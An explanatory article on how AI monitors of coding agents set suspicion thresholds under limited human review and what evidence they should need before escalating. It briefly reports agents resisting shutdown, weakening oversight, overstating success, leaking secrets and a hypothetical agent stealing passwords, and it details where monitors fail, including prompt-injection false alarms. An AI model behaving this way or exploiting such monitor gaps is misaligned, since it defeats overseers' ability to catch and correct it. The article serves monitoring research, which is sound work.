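# What AI monitors miss when they must prove a suspicion before escalating it

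## What an AI monitor does and why it is asked for proof

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads another AI system's actions, output or reasoning and judges whether something is wrong. Companies use monitors mainly on AI agents, which are systems that edit files, run code or make payments as well as answer questions. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that take such actions directly rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. It also reports that nobody yet has mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at the volume firms now deploy them.

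An AI monitor usually passes its suspicions to people, who make the final decision. They have little time, and many of the suspicions are mistaken. One remedy is an *evidence requirement*, a rule that a suspicion goes to a human only if the monitor supplies evidence of a stated kind. The rule reduces false alarms, but it also blocks correct suspicions that the monitor can't support with the required evidence. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends largely on how often that happens.

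### One case, from the agent's log to the reviewer

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in its billing software. The agent repairs the test, but it also opens a file of passwords and adds a line to the build script that sends a small packet of data to an outside address. The monitor reads the session log and gives the case a *suspicion score* of 0.83, which is its estimate of how likely a *violation* is. A violation means that the watched system really did what the monitor exists to catch, which here is stealing passwords. The score is above the company's threshold of 0.70, so the case becomes a *flag*, and the company sends it to a human reviewer, which is called *escalation*.

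The reviewer has to find out what the packet contains and who owns the address. The address may belong to the company's own error-tracking service and the packet may hold only a version number, in which case the reviewer has wasted forty minutes. The log alone may not settle the matter, so a surer way is to run the build script on an isolated machine, with dummy passwords in the file, and look at what it sends. If the packet contains the dummy passwords, that run is a *demonstration*, meaning evidence that anyone can run or replay. This suggests having the monitor do the run itself before it takes up anyone's time.

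Human reviewers have time for only a limited number of cases in a given period, which is called the *audit budget*. Flags already exceed this budget in older fields such as cybersecurity. Srikumar and Nguyen note that analysts there face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical signals among the false ones, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Reviewing an agent's work may be even harder, since the reviewer often needs to know the business as well as the software. Engineers have found ways to reduce the computing that monitoring requires, but these don't reduce the work of the people who review the results. For example, Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one only on the small share that looked risky.

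### What the counts mean

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's agents produce 10,000 cases in a week and that 50 of them are violations.

| | Violations | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,750 | 9,760 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

*Recall*, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of violations that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 200 of 9,950, or about 2%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are violations, here 40 of 240, or one in six. Five of every six flags are wrong even though the monitor flags only about one harmless case in fifty, because harmless cases outnumber violations by 199 to 1.

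Suppose the audit budget is 60 reviews a week. If the reviewers pick 60 of the 240 flags at random, they will find about ten violations, assuming they recognise every violation they see. Recall is 80% when counted at the flag but 20% when counted after human review, so a recall figure means little without knowing which count it uses. In live use, nobody sees the ten violations that the monitor missed, which are in the bottom row of the table. A company can therefore calculate precision from its finished reviews but can only estimate recall.

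The same table shows why an evidence requirement is appealing. If it removed the 200 false flags and kept the 40 true ones, the reviewers could read all 40 and still have capacity for 20 more reviews.

### Where the demand comes from

Software security had a custom of asking for proof long before anyone monitored AI agents. A researcher who reports a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) normally attaches a *proof of concept*, a small program or input that triggers it. Many projects pay for such reports through bug bounties, whose rules reflect this custom. For example, the code-hosting company GitHub says in *How is the bounty reward determined?* that every submission must include step-by-step instructions to reproduce the bug.

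Language models made it easy to write a report that looks right and proves nothing. The fullest account of the result comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that ships in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, opened a bug bounty in April 2019. About five and a half years later, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, he counted 477 reports, of which 73 were real vulnerabilities, 92 were ordinary bugs and 311 were neither. The precision was about 15%, close to that of the invented monitor above. The team didn't mind, because a bad report usually took only a few minutes to dismiss, though the long, well-argued ones took longer.

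The curl project received more and more such reports. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for between half an hour and three hours each, and that eight had arrived in the past week. That is 12 to 96 hours of work for a team on which some members have perhaps three hours a week to give. In January 2026, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty programme would stop at the end of the month. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities had dropped from over 15% in earlier years to below 5%. He attributed only part of this to AI, since reports by humans had also got worse and he had come to suspect many reporters of bad faith.

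According to the same post, proposed code changes gave curl little trouble, unlike vulnerability reports, because some 200 automated jobs test each change before a human looks at it. The team spends no time on a change that fails. People who want a monitor to prove its suspicions want the same arrangement, in which a machine does the first round of checking and the sender bears the consequences of being wrong.

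Curl moved its reporting to GitHub when the bounty ended. *curl security moves again* (2026) then announced that the project would return to HackerOne, the company that hosts many such programmes, from March 1, still without rewards. By late April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk was no longer a problem. The confirmed rate was back at 15–16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 pace. When a reader asked what the project had changed, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The recovery is therefore not evidence that a proof rule works. Ending the payments may have helped, but nobody has separated that effect from the improvement in the tools.

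Better reports did not ease the workload either. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that AI-assisted reports now often include good proofs of concept, which used to be really complicated to produce and now take "just a prompt or two". His team receives more than one report a day, and somebody must still verify each claim, judge its severity and write the patch. Flags that come with proof can use up an audit budget as thoroughly as junk.

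The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that paid for reports of flaws in open-source software, is a similar case. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, stopped taking submissions on March 27 because, it said, AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The fund's rules support this explanation. It paid only for flaws that a project's maintainers had already acknowledged, fixed and published, so an unproved report could never have earned anything, and an evidence requirement would not have prevented the pause. The fund is still often listed among the programs harmed by junk reports, and *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) attributes the pause to a volume of submissions that overwhelmed the people sorting them. Because of the pause, the Node.js project, which maintains a widely used system for running JavaScript, lost the money for its own rewards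 (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

Other projects did receive many unproved reports, and they filtered them in different ways. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Jarom Brown, a security engineer at GitHub, whose team was receiving reports without a proof of concept and attack scenarios that did not survive inspection. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub responded by asking newcomers for a working proof of concept before they submit. Node.js had received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than it could handle. In *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), it began requiring a minimum score for past accuracy from anyone reporting through HackerOne. Filtering by reputation works when many strangers send reports, but it is less useful with a monitor, because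 one system writes every flag and its track record cannot be used to separate its good flags from its bad ones.

The comparison has other limits. Unlike bounty hunters, a monitor isn't motivated by money, and its owner can retune it at will, whereas maintainers can't do that to the public. But the overseers of AI agents, like the maintainers, have too few reviewers to check every report carefully. As the maintainers discovered, a mistaken report also takes far more work to dismiss when it is fluent and detailed than when it is clumsy.

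### Critics that invented bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in model-written code, then had contractors grade each critique on whether it caught the planted bug and whether it invented problems. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers. But models that caught more bugs also invented more, and critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the planted bug. The researchers compared this to the trade-off between precision and recall. They could move along it in either direction by adjusting how strongly the system favoured long critiques, but they could not say which point was best.

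CriticGPT worked on short snippets, could not navigate a repository and produced only text, so a human had to judge every claim from its wording and the code in front of them. Reviewers with tools have since replaced it, including the code reviewer that OpenAI deployed. A system that can execute code can, at least in principle, avoid the trade-off CriticGPT faced by making many claims, testing each one and reporting only those it confirms.

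### A missing proof is weak evidence

That way out depends on what a failed test means. A program has a certain flaw if at least one input triggers it, so finding one such input proves the suspicion right. Failing to find one in ten attempts does not prove the suspicion wrong, because an untried input might still trigger the flaw.

Agarwal's project, a 31-day hunt for defects in widely used software with teams of AI agents, contains an example of each kind. In OpenSSL, an encryption library, the agents reported a flaw that would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacts to corrupted ones. Ten of the more than 80 agents on that campaign were assigned to review the finding, and all ten endorsed it. Then a fresh instance compiled the library and ran three test cases. The responses that had to differ for the attack to work were identical, which ruled out the flaw.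 This is a strong argument for testing, but the test contradicted the claim, which is much more than failing to support it.

In the other example, the error went the opposite way. Agents found an arithmetic overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, but voted unanimously to drop it because the smallest input known to trigger it was 174 megabytes and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver that. An agent with a different assignment later searched the possible inputs again and found a trigger of 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. The reviewers had treated the lack of a convincing trigger as a refutation, though nobody had shown the overflow to be harmless. Agarwal acknowledges that this rescue depended on human intervention and that the project did not measure recall. Its reviewers rejected about 135 of some 171 candidates, and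 it is unknown how many others of those were real flaws.

The table of counts shows how much a missing demonstration should lower suspicion. Suppose the monitor can demonstrate 20 of its 40 true flags and none of its 200 false ones. Of the 220 flags left without a demonstration, 20 are violations, which is one in eleven, down from one in six among all flags. That is still about eighteen times the rate among all 10,000 cases, which is one in 200. If the monitor could demonstrate 38 of the 40, only two of the 202 unproved flags would be violations, and a reviewer could set them aside with much less worry.

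How much a missing proof means therefore depends on the *demonstration rate*, *d*, which is the share of true flags for which the monitor produces accepted evidence. It is one half in the first version of the example and 95% in the second. Researchers can try to measure it for software bugs, as they did in the AnyPoC experiment. The rate may well be lower for dangerous behaviour by agents, because a flawed program stays the same while a tester tries different inputs, whereas an agent may have misbehaved only once, in circumstances that nobody can recreate.

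The example also assumed that every proof is valid, so that no false flag comes with one. During Agarwal's work on another encryption library, wolfSSL, a proof of concept appeared to confirm a leak but had actually detected its own calculation. The *false-proof rate*, *e*, is the share of false flags for which a monitor produces evidence that a checker wrongly accepts. If *e* is high, a demonstration no longer reliably separates real problems from false flags, and the reviewer is back to judging a persuasive document.

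## Setting the suspicion threshold when human reviews are limited

The company in the billing case chose a threshold of 0.70. A lower threshold catches more violations but gives the reviewers more cases than they can read. The right threshold depends on how many cases the reviewers can handle and how many harmless cases score highly. This choice comes before any decision about proof, because an evidence requirement applies only to cases that have passed the threshold.

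### Fifty reviews for 309 flags

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 sessions a day and ten of those sessions contain a violation. The monitor flags nine of the ten, along with about 300 (3%) of the 9,990 harmless sessions. The reviewers have time to check 50 of these roughly 309 daily flags, and the monitor's precision is about 3%, meaning that about 3% of the flagged sessions contain a violation.

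| What the reviewers read | Violations found per day | Recall after review |
|---|---|---|
| All 309 flags | 9 | 90% |
| 50 flags at random | about 1.5 | 15% |
| The 50 highest scores | 5 | 50% |

The figure in the second row is 50 × 9/309. The third row assumes that half of the ten violations score high enough to be in the top 50, and all three rows assume that reviewers recognise every violation they see. The monitor flags 90% of violations in every row. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first more than triples the number of violations found, without any change to the monitor. An evidence requirement would change which flags get the 50 reviews, so reviewers could find more or fewer than five violations.

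Precision is this low mainly because violations are so rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real transcripts, found a much higher rate. In a public dataset of coding sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. If 1.9% of the 10,000 sessions were violations, the same monitor would flag 171 of 190 violations and about 294 harmless sessions, for a precision of 37%. The 1.9% is uncertain because it depends on the judges that labelled the sessions. If a judge wrongly labelled one harmless session in a hundred a violation, those errors alone would produce about half of that figure.

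### Calibrating on harmless cases

Fifty sessions are 0.5% of 10,000, so the company can get much the same result as reading the top 50 by raising its threshold until only 0.5% of sessions exceed it. To find that threshold, it runs the monitor on a large set of harmless sessions and takes the suspicion score that only one in 200 exceeds. It then runs the monitor on known violations. The share that scores above the threshold is the recall, counted at the flag, that the company gets with 50 reviews.

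Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, apply this reasoning to about 6,200 synthetic conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. Their monitors rate messages from 1 to 10 as the conversation unfolds and flag a session as soon as one message reaches the threshold. They allow a monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless sessions and report the highest recall it can reach within that limit. They avoid measures that depend on precision because precision varies with how common violations are, and benchmark designers make violations far more common than they are in real use. The false-positive rate doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the harmless sessions.

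For their main results, Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold on the same harmless sessions they used to measure the false-positive rate, which makes the monitor look better than it is. As a check, they also set the threshold on a separate tenth of the harmless sessions, and recall barely changed.

Their separate tenth contained only 58 harmless sessions for one kind of attack and 94 for the other. That is workable with a limit of 10% but far too few for a limit of 0.5%, because a single session out of 58 is already 1.7%. Even with 2,000 harmless sessions, only about ten would fall above the right threshold, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.92%, or 24 to 92 flags a day in the example. With 10,000 harmless sessions, the range narrows to about 37 to 66 flags a day.

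A company that handles 10,000 sessions a day has enough data to set the threshold, and it doesn't need to label the sessions first. Its reviewers have to handle all flags, not just false ones, so it can set the threshold on ordinary traffic without removing the few violations. Pramod and colleagues point out that where misuse is rare, limiting all flags is nearly the same as limiting false ones.

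However, a fixed threshold doesn't produce the same number of flags every day. If it produces 50 on average, it will exceed the budget on about half of all days. An average of 40 would stay within the budget on about nineteen days in twenty, provided that flags arrive independently, which they may not if one faulty tool sets off many sessions at once. Reviewing the 50 highest scores at the end of each day keeps to the budget but delays every review until then. Pramod and colleagues stress that some misuse needs a faster response, since nobody can recall data that an agent has already sent out. A company might reasonably combine the two methods by reviewing sessions above a high threshold immediately, then using any remaining capacity at the end of the day on the highest-scoring sessions not yet reviewed.

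The choice of harmless sessions matters as much as their number. Pramod and colleagues built 1,644 sessions in which a user leads the agent towards something harmful and the agent then refuses. An agent that refused at the first harmful step had done nothing wrong, but monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these sessions on most of the models tested. A company that calibrates on routine office work would not anticipate these false alarms. If 200 of its 10,000 daily sessions contained such a refusal and the monitor flagged 40% of them, the resulting 80 flags would exceed the whole audit budget.

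Recall also doesn't measure when a flag arrives. For harmful goals that a user had split into innocent-looking requests, most of the monitors in the benchmark flagged between 78% and 96% of the violations. But their first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 14% to 50% of the violations. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often on harmless preparatory steps. An early flag may be a useful warning, but it is hard to support with proof because the agent has not yet done the harm that the monitor would have to prove.

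### When too many harmless cases get the top score

A threshold can separate two cases only if their scores differ. Suppose a monitor gives 10 out of 10 to 5% of harmless sessions. A threshold of 10 flags all of them, about 500 a day in the running example, and a higher threshold flags nothing, so no setting would send the reviewers just 50. Pramod and colleagues call the share of harmless sessions that get the top score the monitor's saturation floor. If that floor is above the false-positive rate the reviewers can handle, the monitor has no usable threshold.

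They found an extreme case with prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it. One monitor read the whole conversation and rated how malicious its tasks were overall. Every test session contained a planted instruction, but in the harmless sessions the agent ignored it. The monitor still gave its top score to 63% of the harmless sessions, because it reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent obeyed. When the researchers showed the monitor the same conversation but asked about the agent's current action instead, it flagged 99.7% of the violations while staying within the 10% limit. Adjusting the threshold could not have fixed the first version, because the problem was the question the monitor had been given.

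Even the better monitors had trouble with smaller budgets. The researchers chose 10% because it was the loosest common limit at which most monitors had a usable threshold. They tested three main monitors, built on Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, against two kinds of attack, and at a 2% limit five of the six combinations had no usable threshold. The running example needs a limit of 0.5%. At 10%, its reviewers would face about 1,000 false flags a day, so high recall at that limit is weak evidence of what 50 reviews can catch.

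Coarse scores cause a milder form of the same problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, which returned a single whole number for each message, flagged about 14% of harmless sessions at a threshold of 9. At 10 it flagged none of them, but its recall on the split requests was only 55%. The company would have to choose between these two thresholds even if its reviewers could handle flags on 5% of harmless sessions. For models they ran themselves, the researchers averaged five ratings, which gave steps of 0.2 and so more possible thresholds, although averaging doesn't help when all five ratings are 10.

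Ranking the flags does not solve the problem either, because tied scores have no order. If five violations and 100 harmless sessions share the top score, reviewers who read 50 of the 105 sessions will find 2.4 of the five violations on average.

Counting how many different scores a monitor produces before trusting any threshold can expose a scoring failure. In one setup with Alibaba's Qwen3.6, the model used up its whole output allowance on preliminary reasoning and never reached the score, so the software recorded the minimum. The monitor then did no better than chance at ranking violations above harmless sessions, although with the reasoning switched off it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. The number of distinct scores had dropped from 303 to 10, which anyone could have noticed without knowing which sessions were violations.

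### Calls, sessions and warning signs

An agent session usually consists of many model calls, so a monitor that checks each call has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent holds a secret that its operator has told it never to share, and a second agent presses it for the secret for up to 20 rounds. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text, is used to identify the call in which the first agent gives in.

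Raghav set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. On new episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%). It also flagged 5.5% of calls in the 51 episodes where the agent refused throughout. Those episodes had a median of 23 calls, and 30 of them (59%) contained at least one false alarm. If false alarms had been independent, a 5% rate over 23 calls would have flagged 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%, of the episodes. The actual share was lower because false alarms tended to occur in the same episodes.

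Whether 5% is acceptable therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. If a reviewer looks only at the flagged call, the rate per call determines the workload. If the alarm halts the agent or sends the whole session to a human, the rate per session matters instead. In the running example, where at most 0.5% of sessions should be flagged, a monitor that checked 23 independent calls per session could flag only about one harmless call in 4,600.

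Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that flagged two of the 51 refusing episodes. It caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes, compared with 33 at the original threshold. He chose it using the test episodes to show the trade-off, so it could perform worse in use. When he used the probe's training episodes to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of refusing episodes, it flagged 29% of those in the test set. It seems a monitor's owner should calibrate the threshold on sessions not used to build the monitor, and count flags in the same unit that reviewers will receive.

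Long lists of warning signs multiply the chances of a false alarm in a similar way. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives an example of surveillance of people. A system checks 1,000 attributes, an innocent person matches each with a probability of 0.5%, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is about one in 30 decillion (a 3 followed by 34 zeros). But the system counts matches on any 15 attributes, so it would flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million.

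That is only 0.02% of them, and a monitor with that false-positive rate would produce about two false flags a day in the running example. If the list grew to 2,000 such attributes and the threshold stayed at 15, the rate would rise to about 8%, or more than 800 false flags a day. These figures assume that matches are independent, which is doubtful for agents, but they are still a good reason to recalibrate whenever someone adds checks to a monitor.

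### Requiring two detectors to agree

One way to try to reduce false alarms is to act only when a second detector confirms the first. Raghav tested a rule that halted an episode when the probe and a text-based detector both flagged the same call. The second detector was either a commercial model that read the conversation or a simple word-count classifier trained on earlier episodes. When at most one in twenty refusing episodes could be halted, the best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10. When the limit was one in ten, the best pairing caught 15 and the probe alone caught 17.

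The samples are too small for a difference of one or two episodes to mean anything, but the absence of a gain is still informative because the comparison favoured the pairings. Raghav picked all the thresholds on the test episodes, and the pairings had more thresholds to tune. He attributes the result to the weak second detector. At such strict settings it missed most of the leaks by itself, so requiring its agreement discarded leaks that the probe had found.

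An evidence requirement carries the same risk because it also lets a flag through only if a second condition holds. But both of Raghav's detectors worked from the same input, whereas a monitor that runs the suspicious build script and records what it sends obtains information that was not in the log. He recommends passing an alarm to a reviewer that also has different information, such as a human or a check on the agent's drafted reply.

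### What a review has to be worth

So far the audit budget has fixed the threshold. But a budget can't show whether a review is worth doing, and a company with idle reviewers could still waste their time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this that they used in building OpenAI's automated code reviewer. They wanted it to report a bug only when the expected benefit exceeded the expected cost.

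Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct, *S* the harm avoided if it is, *V* the cost of having a human check it, and *F* the further damage done by a false alarm, such as an interruption or a loss of trust. The expected net value of sending the flag is

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

The cost *V* appears in full because someone has to check the flag whether or not it is right. Setting the expression to zero and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*S* + *F*) = *V* + *F*. The break-even probability is therefore

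*P\** = (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose a check loses 1 unit of value and a false alarm loses a further 4. If a correct flag avoids harm worth 10 units, as it might for a minor bug, *P\** is 5/14, or 36%. If the harm is worth 1,000 units, *P\** is 5/1,004, or about 0.5%. A reviewer should therefore ignore a flag with a 25% chance of being right when the harm is worth 10 units, but look into one with a 1% chance when the harm is worth 1,000.

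In the running example, the 50 highest-scoring flags contain five violations, so each flag has on average a 10% chance of being correct. Reading them is worthwhile if catching a violation avoids harm worth more than 46 times the cost of a check. The other 259 flags contain four violations, or about 1.5%, and reading those is worthwhile above about 320 times the cost of a check. If a violation does harm worth 1,000 checks, both groups are worth reading, and the company loses money by employing only enough reviewers for 50 flags. A stricter threshold would shrink the queue to fit the staff, but by the formula, hiring more reviewers is the better choice. If a violation does harm worth 10 checks, neither group is worth reading as a whole, though a few of the highest-scoring flags might be.

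The formula needs the probability that an individual flag is a violation, but a suspicion score of 0.83 does not mean an 83% chance. In the example, only one in ten of the top 50 flags is a violation, whatever scores the monitor gave them. The company can use past reviews to estimate the probability for each range of scores, for instance by calculating what share of flags scored between 0.8 and 0.9 turned out to be violations.

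The other difficulty is estimating the harm, *S*. Once *S* is much larger than the other terms, the break-even point *P\** is almost inversely proportional to it, so an estimate of *S* that is wrong by a factor of ten makes *P\** wrong by nearly the same factor. An engineer can roughly estimate the harm from an ordinary bug. The harm from an agent stealing passwords is much harder to estimate, and people who disagree about the right threshold may really be disagreeing about the size of that harm.

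### Why OpenAI's code reviewer favours precision

Trębacz and colleagues say they gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because people bypass slow or noisy defences, which then catch nothing. They also note that many apparent bugs are misreadings of what the programmer wanted, and that even a correct comment can have negative value, for example when it points out a typing error in someone's private research notes. Users can adjust the balance by instructing the reviewer to report only the most certain and serious problems, or as many as it can find.

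The trade-off also depended on the monitor's access and training. A version of GPT-5 that saw only the changed lines found many important bugs but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, the same model caught more critical problems and made fewer mistakes. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. If a company is unhappy with every available threshold, giving the monitor more context and tools may therefore help more than adjusting the threshold.

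By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This rate is an imperfect measure of precision, since an author may follow a needless suggestion or ignore a good one, and it does not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

OpenAI wants a different kind of checker for training. When a model is learning to write code, automated checks grade its attempts, and Trębacz and colleagues want those checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they also raise false alarms. The checks can use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer must often guess what the programmer meant. No human spends time on each finding during training, so *V* is close to zero and *F* is small, and a low probability is enough to justify a report.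 The researchers warn that a single checker for both purposes could fail at both. A model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive checker might start writing overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates the people who use it.

The argument for preferring precision applies only partly to dangerous behaviour by agents. False alerts wear down security analysts too, but a company can require its own staff to read flags, whereas a programmer can switch off a code reviewer. The harm avoided is also much larger, which lowers the break-even probability. OpenAI's threshold suits a tool that comments on ordinary bugs, but copying it into a monitor for stolen passwords would be a mistake.

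### Few alerts and unknown recall

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to its March 2026 account, the monitor was built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and read everything the agent saw, did and reasoned. The more severe cases went to a human within 30 minutes. The monitor produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of runs.

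That is at most one alert in 10,000 runs. At that rate, the company in the running example would get no more than one flag a day, and its 50 reviews would be more than enough. The rate is roughly 200 times lower than the 1.9% of public coding sessions that contained severe weakening of oversight, but the two figures don't contradict each other because they cover different agents and definitions of misbehaviour. A low number of alerts could mean that the agents rarely do anything seriously wrong, that the threshold is high, or that the monitor misses a good deal.

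OpenAI did offer some evidence about misses. Its monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported independently, as well as others that nobody had reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not measure recall, because employees report what they notice, and behaviour that people notice is probably also easier for a monitor to spot.

Suppose there are 100 violations, 40 conspicuous and 60 hard to see. Employees report ten, all conspicuous. The monitor catches all 40 conspicuous violations and six of the others. It therefore catches all ten that employees reported, but its recall is 46%. Even if the ten reports had been a random sample of all violations, catching all ten would be compatible with a recall of about 75%.

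The recall test for OpenAI's code reviewer has a similar gap, which Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. They measured how many bugs the new reviewer found among those that an earlier model had flagged and humans had confirmed. Bugs that the earlier model overlooked were not in the test, so missing them did not lower the new reviewer's recall score.

A company can plant violations and count how many the monitor flags, as OpenAI's contractors did with bugs for CriticGPT, though planted cases may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Checking unflagged sessions at random avoids this problem but takes far too long when violations are rare. In the running example, only one violation a day is among the 9,691 unflagged sessions, so reviewers who used all 50 daily reviews on random checks would find one about every 194 days. Checking the 259 flags just below the top 50 is more productive.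 Five of these reviews a day would find a violation about every 13 days and give the company a rough idea of what it misses by reviewing only the top 50.

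## Choosing what counts as proof

A company that requires evidence has to decide what evidence to accept. In the billing case, the monitor could send only its suspicion score of 0.83. It could add a sentence describing the suspected behavior, or quote the log lines in which the agent opened the password file and edited the build script. A second monitor could confirm the suspicion. Or the monitor could run the script on an isolated machine with dummy passwords and record what the script sends. A stricter standard generally leaves the reviewer less work but blocks more true flags.

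### Five grades of evidence

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it costs | True flags it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare score | The case resembles violations | Little to produce, but the reviewer must do the whole investigation | None, beyond cases below the threshold |
| Stated reason | What the monitor suspects | Some extra output, and time to check the claim | Those the monitor can detect but not explain |
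| Quoted passage | The words or actions are on record | A search of the record | Omissions, and harm spread over many innocent-looking steps |
| Agreement by a second detector | The suspicion doesn't rest on one detector's quirk | A second system | Those that only one detector can see |
| Demonstration | The behaviour occurs again under stated conditions | Tools, computing time and an isolated machine | Those that nobody can recreate |

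The order is approximate. For example, two detectors can agree on a score without citing anything, so a company may want a quotation as well as agreement.

A detector that gives only a score can still be a good one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares ways to detect false successes, in which an agent reports finishing a task it has not finished. When each method could flag 10% of runs, a small statistical model caught 72% of the false successes and the best language-model judge caught 13%. The statistical model takes about a millisecond per run but gives no reasons, so a rule that required reasons would exclude the better detector. However, half of its flags were wrong, and the figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes. If the rate were one in 1,000, only about 1% of its flags would be right, and the reviewer would have only a score to start from.

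A stated reason gives the reviewer somewhere to look, but it can be wrong even when the flag is correct. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 language models a specification and a short module of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and asked whether the module met the specification. Each model judged 114 buggy modules and 114 correct ones without running them. Across models, 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41%. Two other models flagged a module with a faulty reset but blamed legal syntax. An engineer who checked only that explanation would have dismissed a real bug.

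Quotations are easier to check because software can confirm that the passage is in the record. They also leave less to read. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a monitor in which one model picks the suspicious steps out of a long session and another scores only those steps. But if the first model misses a suspicious step, that step can't affect the score.

Agreement is most useful when the detectors have different information. *HALLMARK* (2026) examines software that looks for invented citations by searching databases of publications. Flagging citations missing from at least one of three databases gave a false-positive rate of 73%, while flagging only those missing from all three gave 5%. The stricter rule missed more citations with corrupted details, presumably because a real paper cited with the wrong year still matches an entry somewhere. A separate check for contradictory details caught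 these citations.

Asking the same model again adds much less. When Mahmud drew five answers per module from each of three models, 93–94% of the modules got five identical verdicts, and taking the majority verdict did not improve accuracy. Requiring agreement from a weak detector can also discard true flags for no benefit, as Raghav found when he paired his probe with text-based detectors.

A demonstration needs to include the input, the software versions, the command and the expected outcome, so someone else can rerun it. The monitor also needs permission to run suspicious code, which is dangerous unless the machine is properly isolated.

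### Which violations a monitor can demonstrate

A flaw in code is usually the easiest violation to demonstrate. Suppose an agent changes a scoring program to accept answers with a similar meaning, although the specification requires an exact match. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, put 500 similar silent changes into existing software. The software's own tests passed before and after each change. For each change, the researchers also had a new test that passed on the original code and failed on the altered code. Anyone with a copy of the software can rerun such a test.

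Intent is much harder to prove, even when nobody disputes the act. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Self-preservation is one possible motive, but Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when its instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. The log of one run can show that a model interfered with the shutdown, but researchers needed further runs with different instructions to learn anything about why.

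Deception raises a similar problem, because calling a false or misleading statement deceptive requires a claim about what the model believed and wanted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to conceal the bias, or just acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people.

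A tester could change the nationality in an application and find that the summary becomes harsher. That would show the bias but leave the question of deception open. Smith and colleagues recommend putting the model in closely related situations that change its beliefs and checking whether it acts differently. They warn that this is difficult, and that the question may have no definite answer for current models.

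To prove that an agent underperformed deliberately, a monitor must also show that the agent could have done better. Suppose an agent scores 60% on a programming test and 80% on the same test with different instructions. The second result shows that it can do better, but the first set of instructions may have confused it. Written reasoning in which the agent plans to hold back would be stronger evidence, but a rule that accepted only demonstrations would exclude it. Smith and colleagues consider labels drawn from written reasoning sound for current models, though they doubt that such labels will be a complete solution in future.

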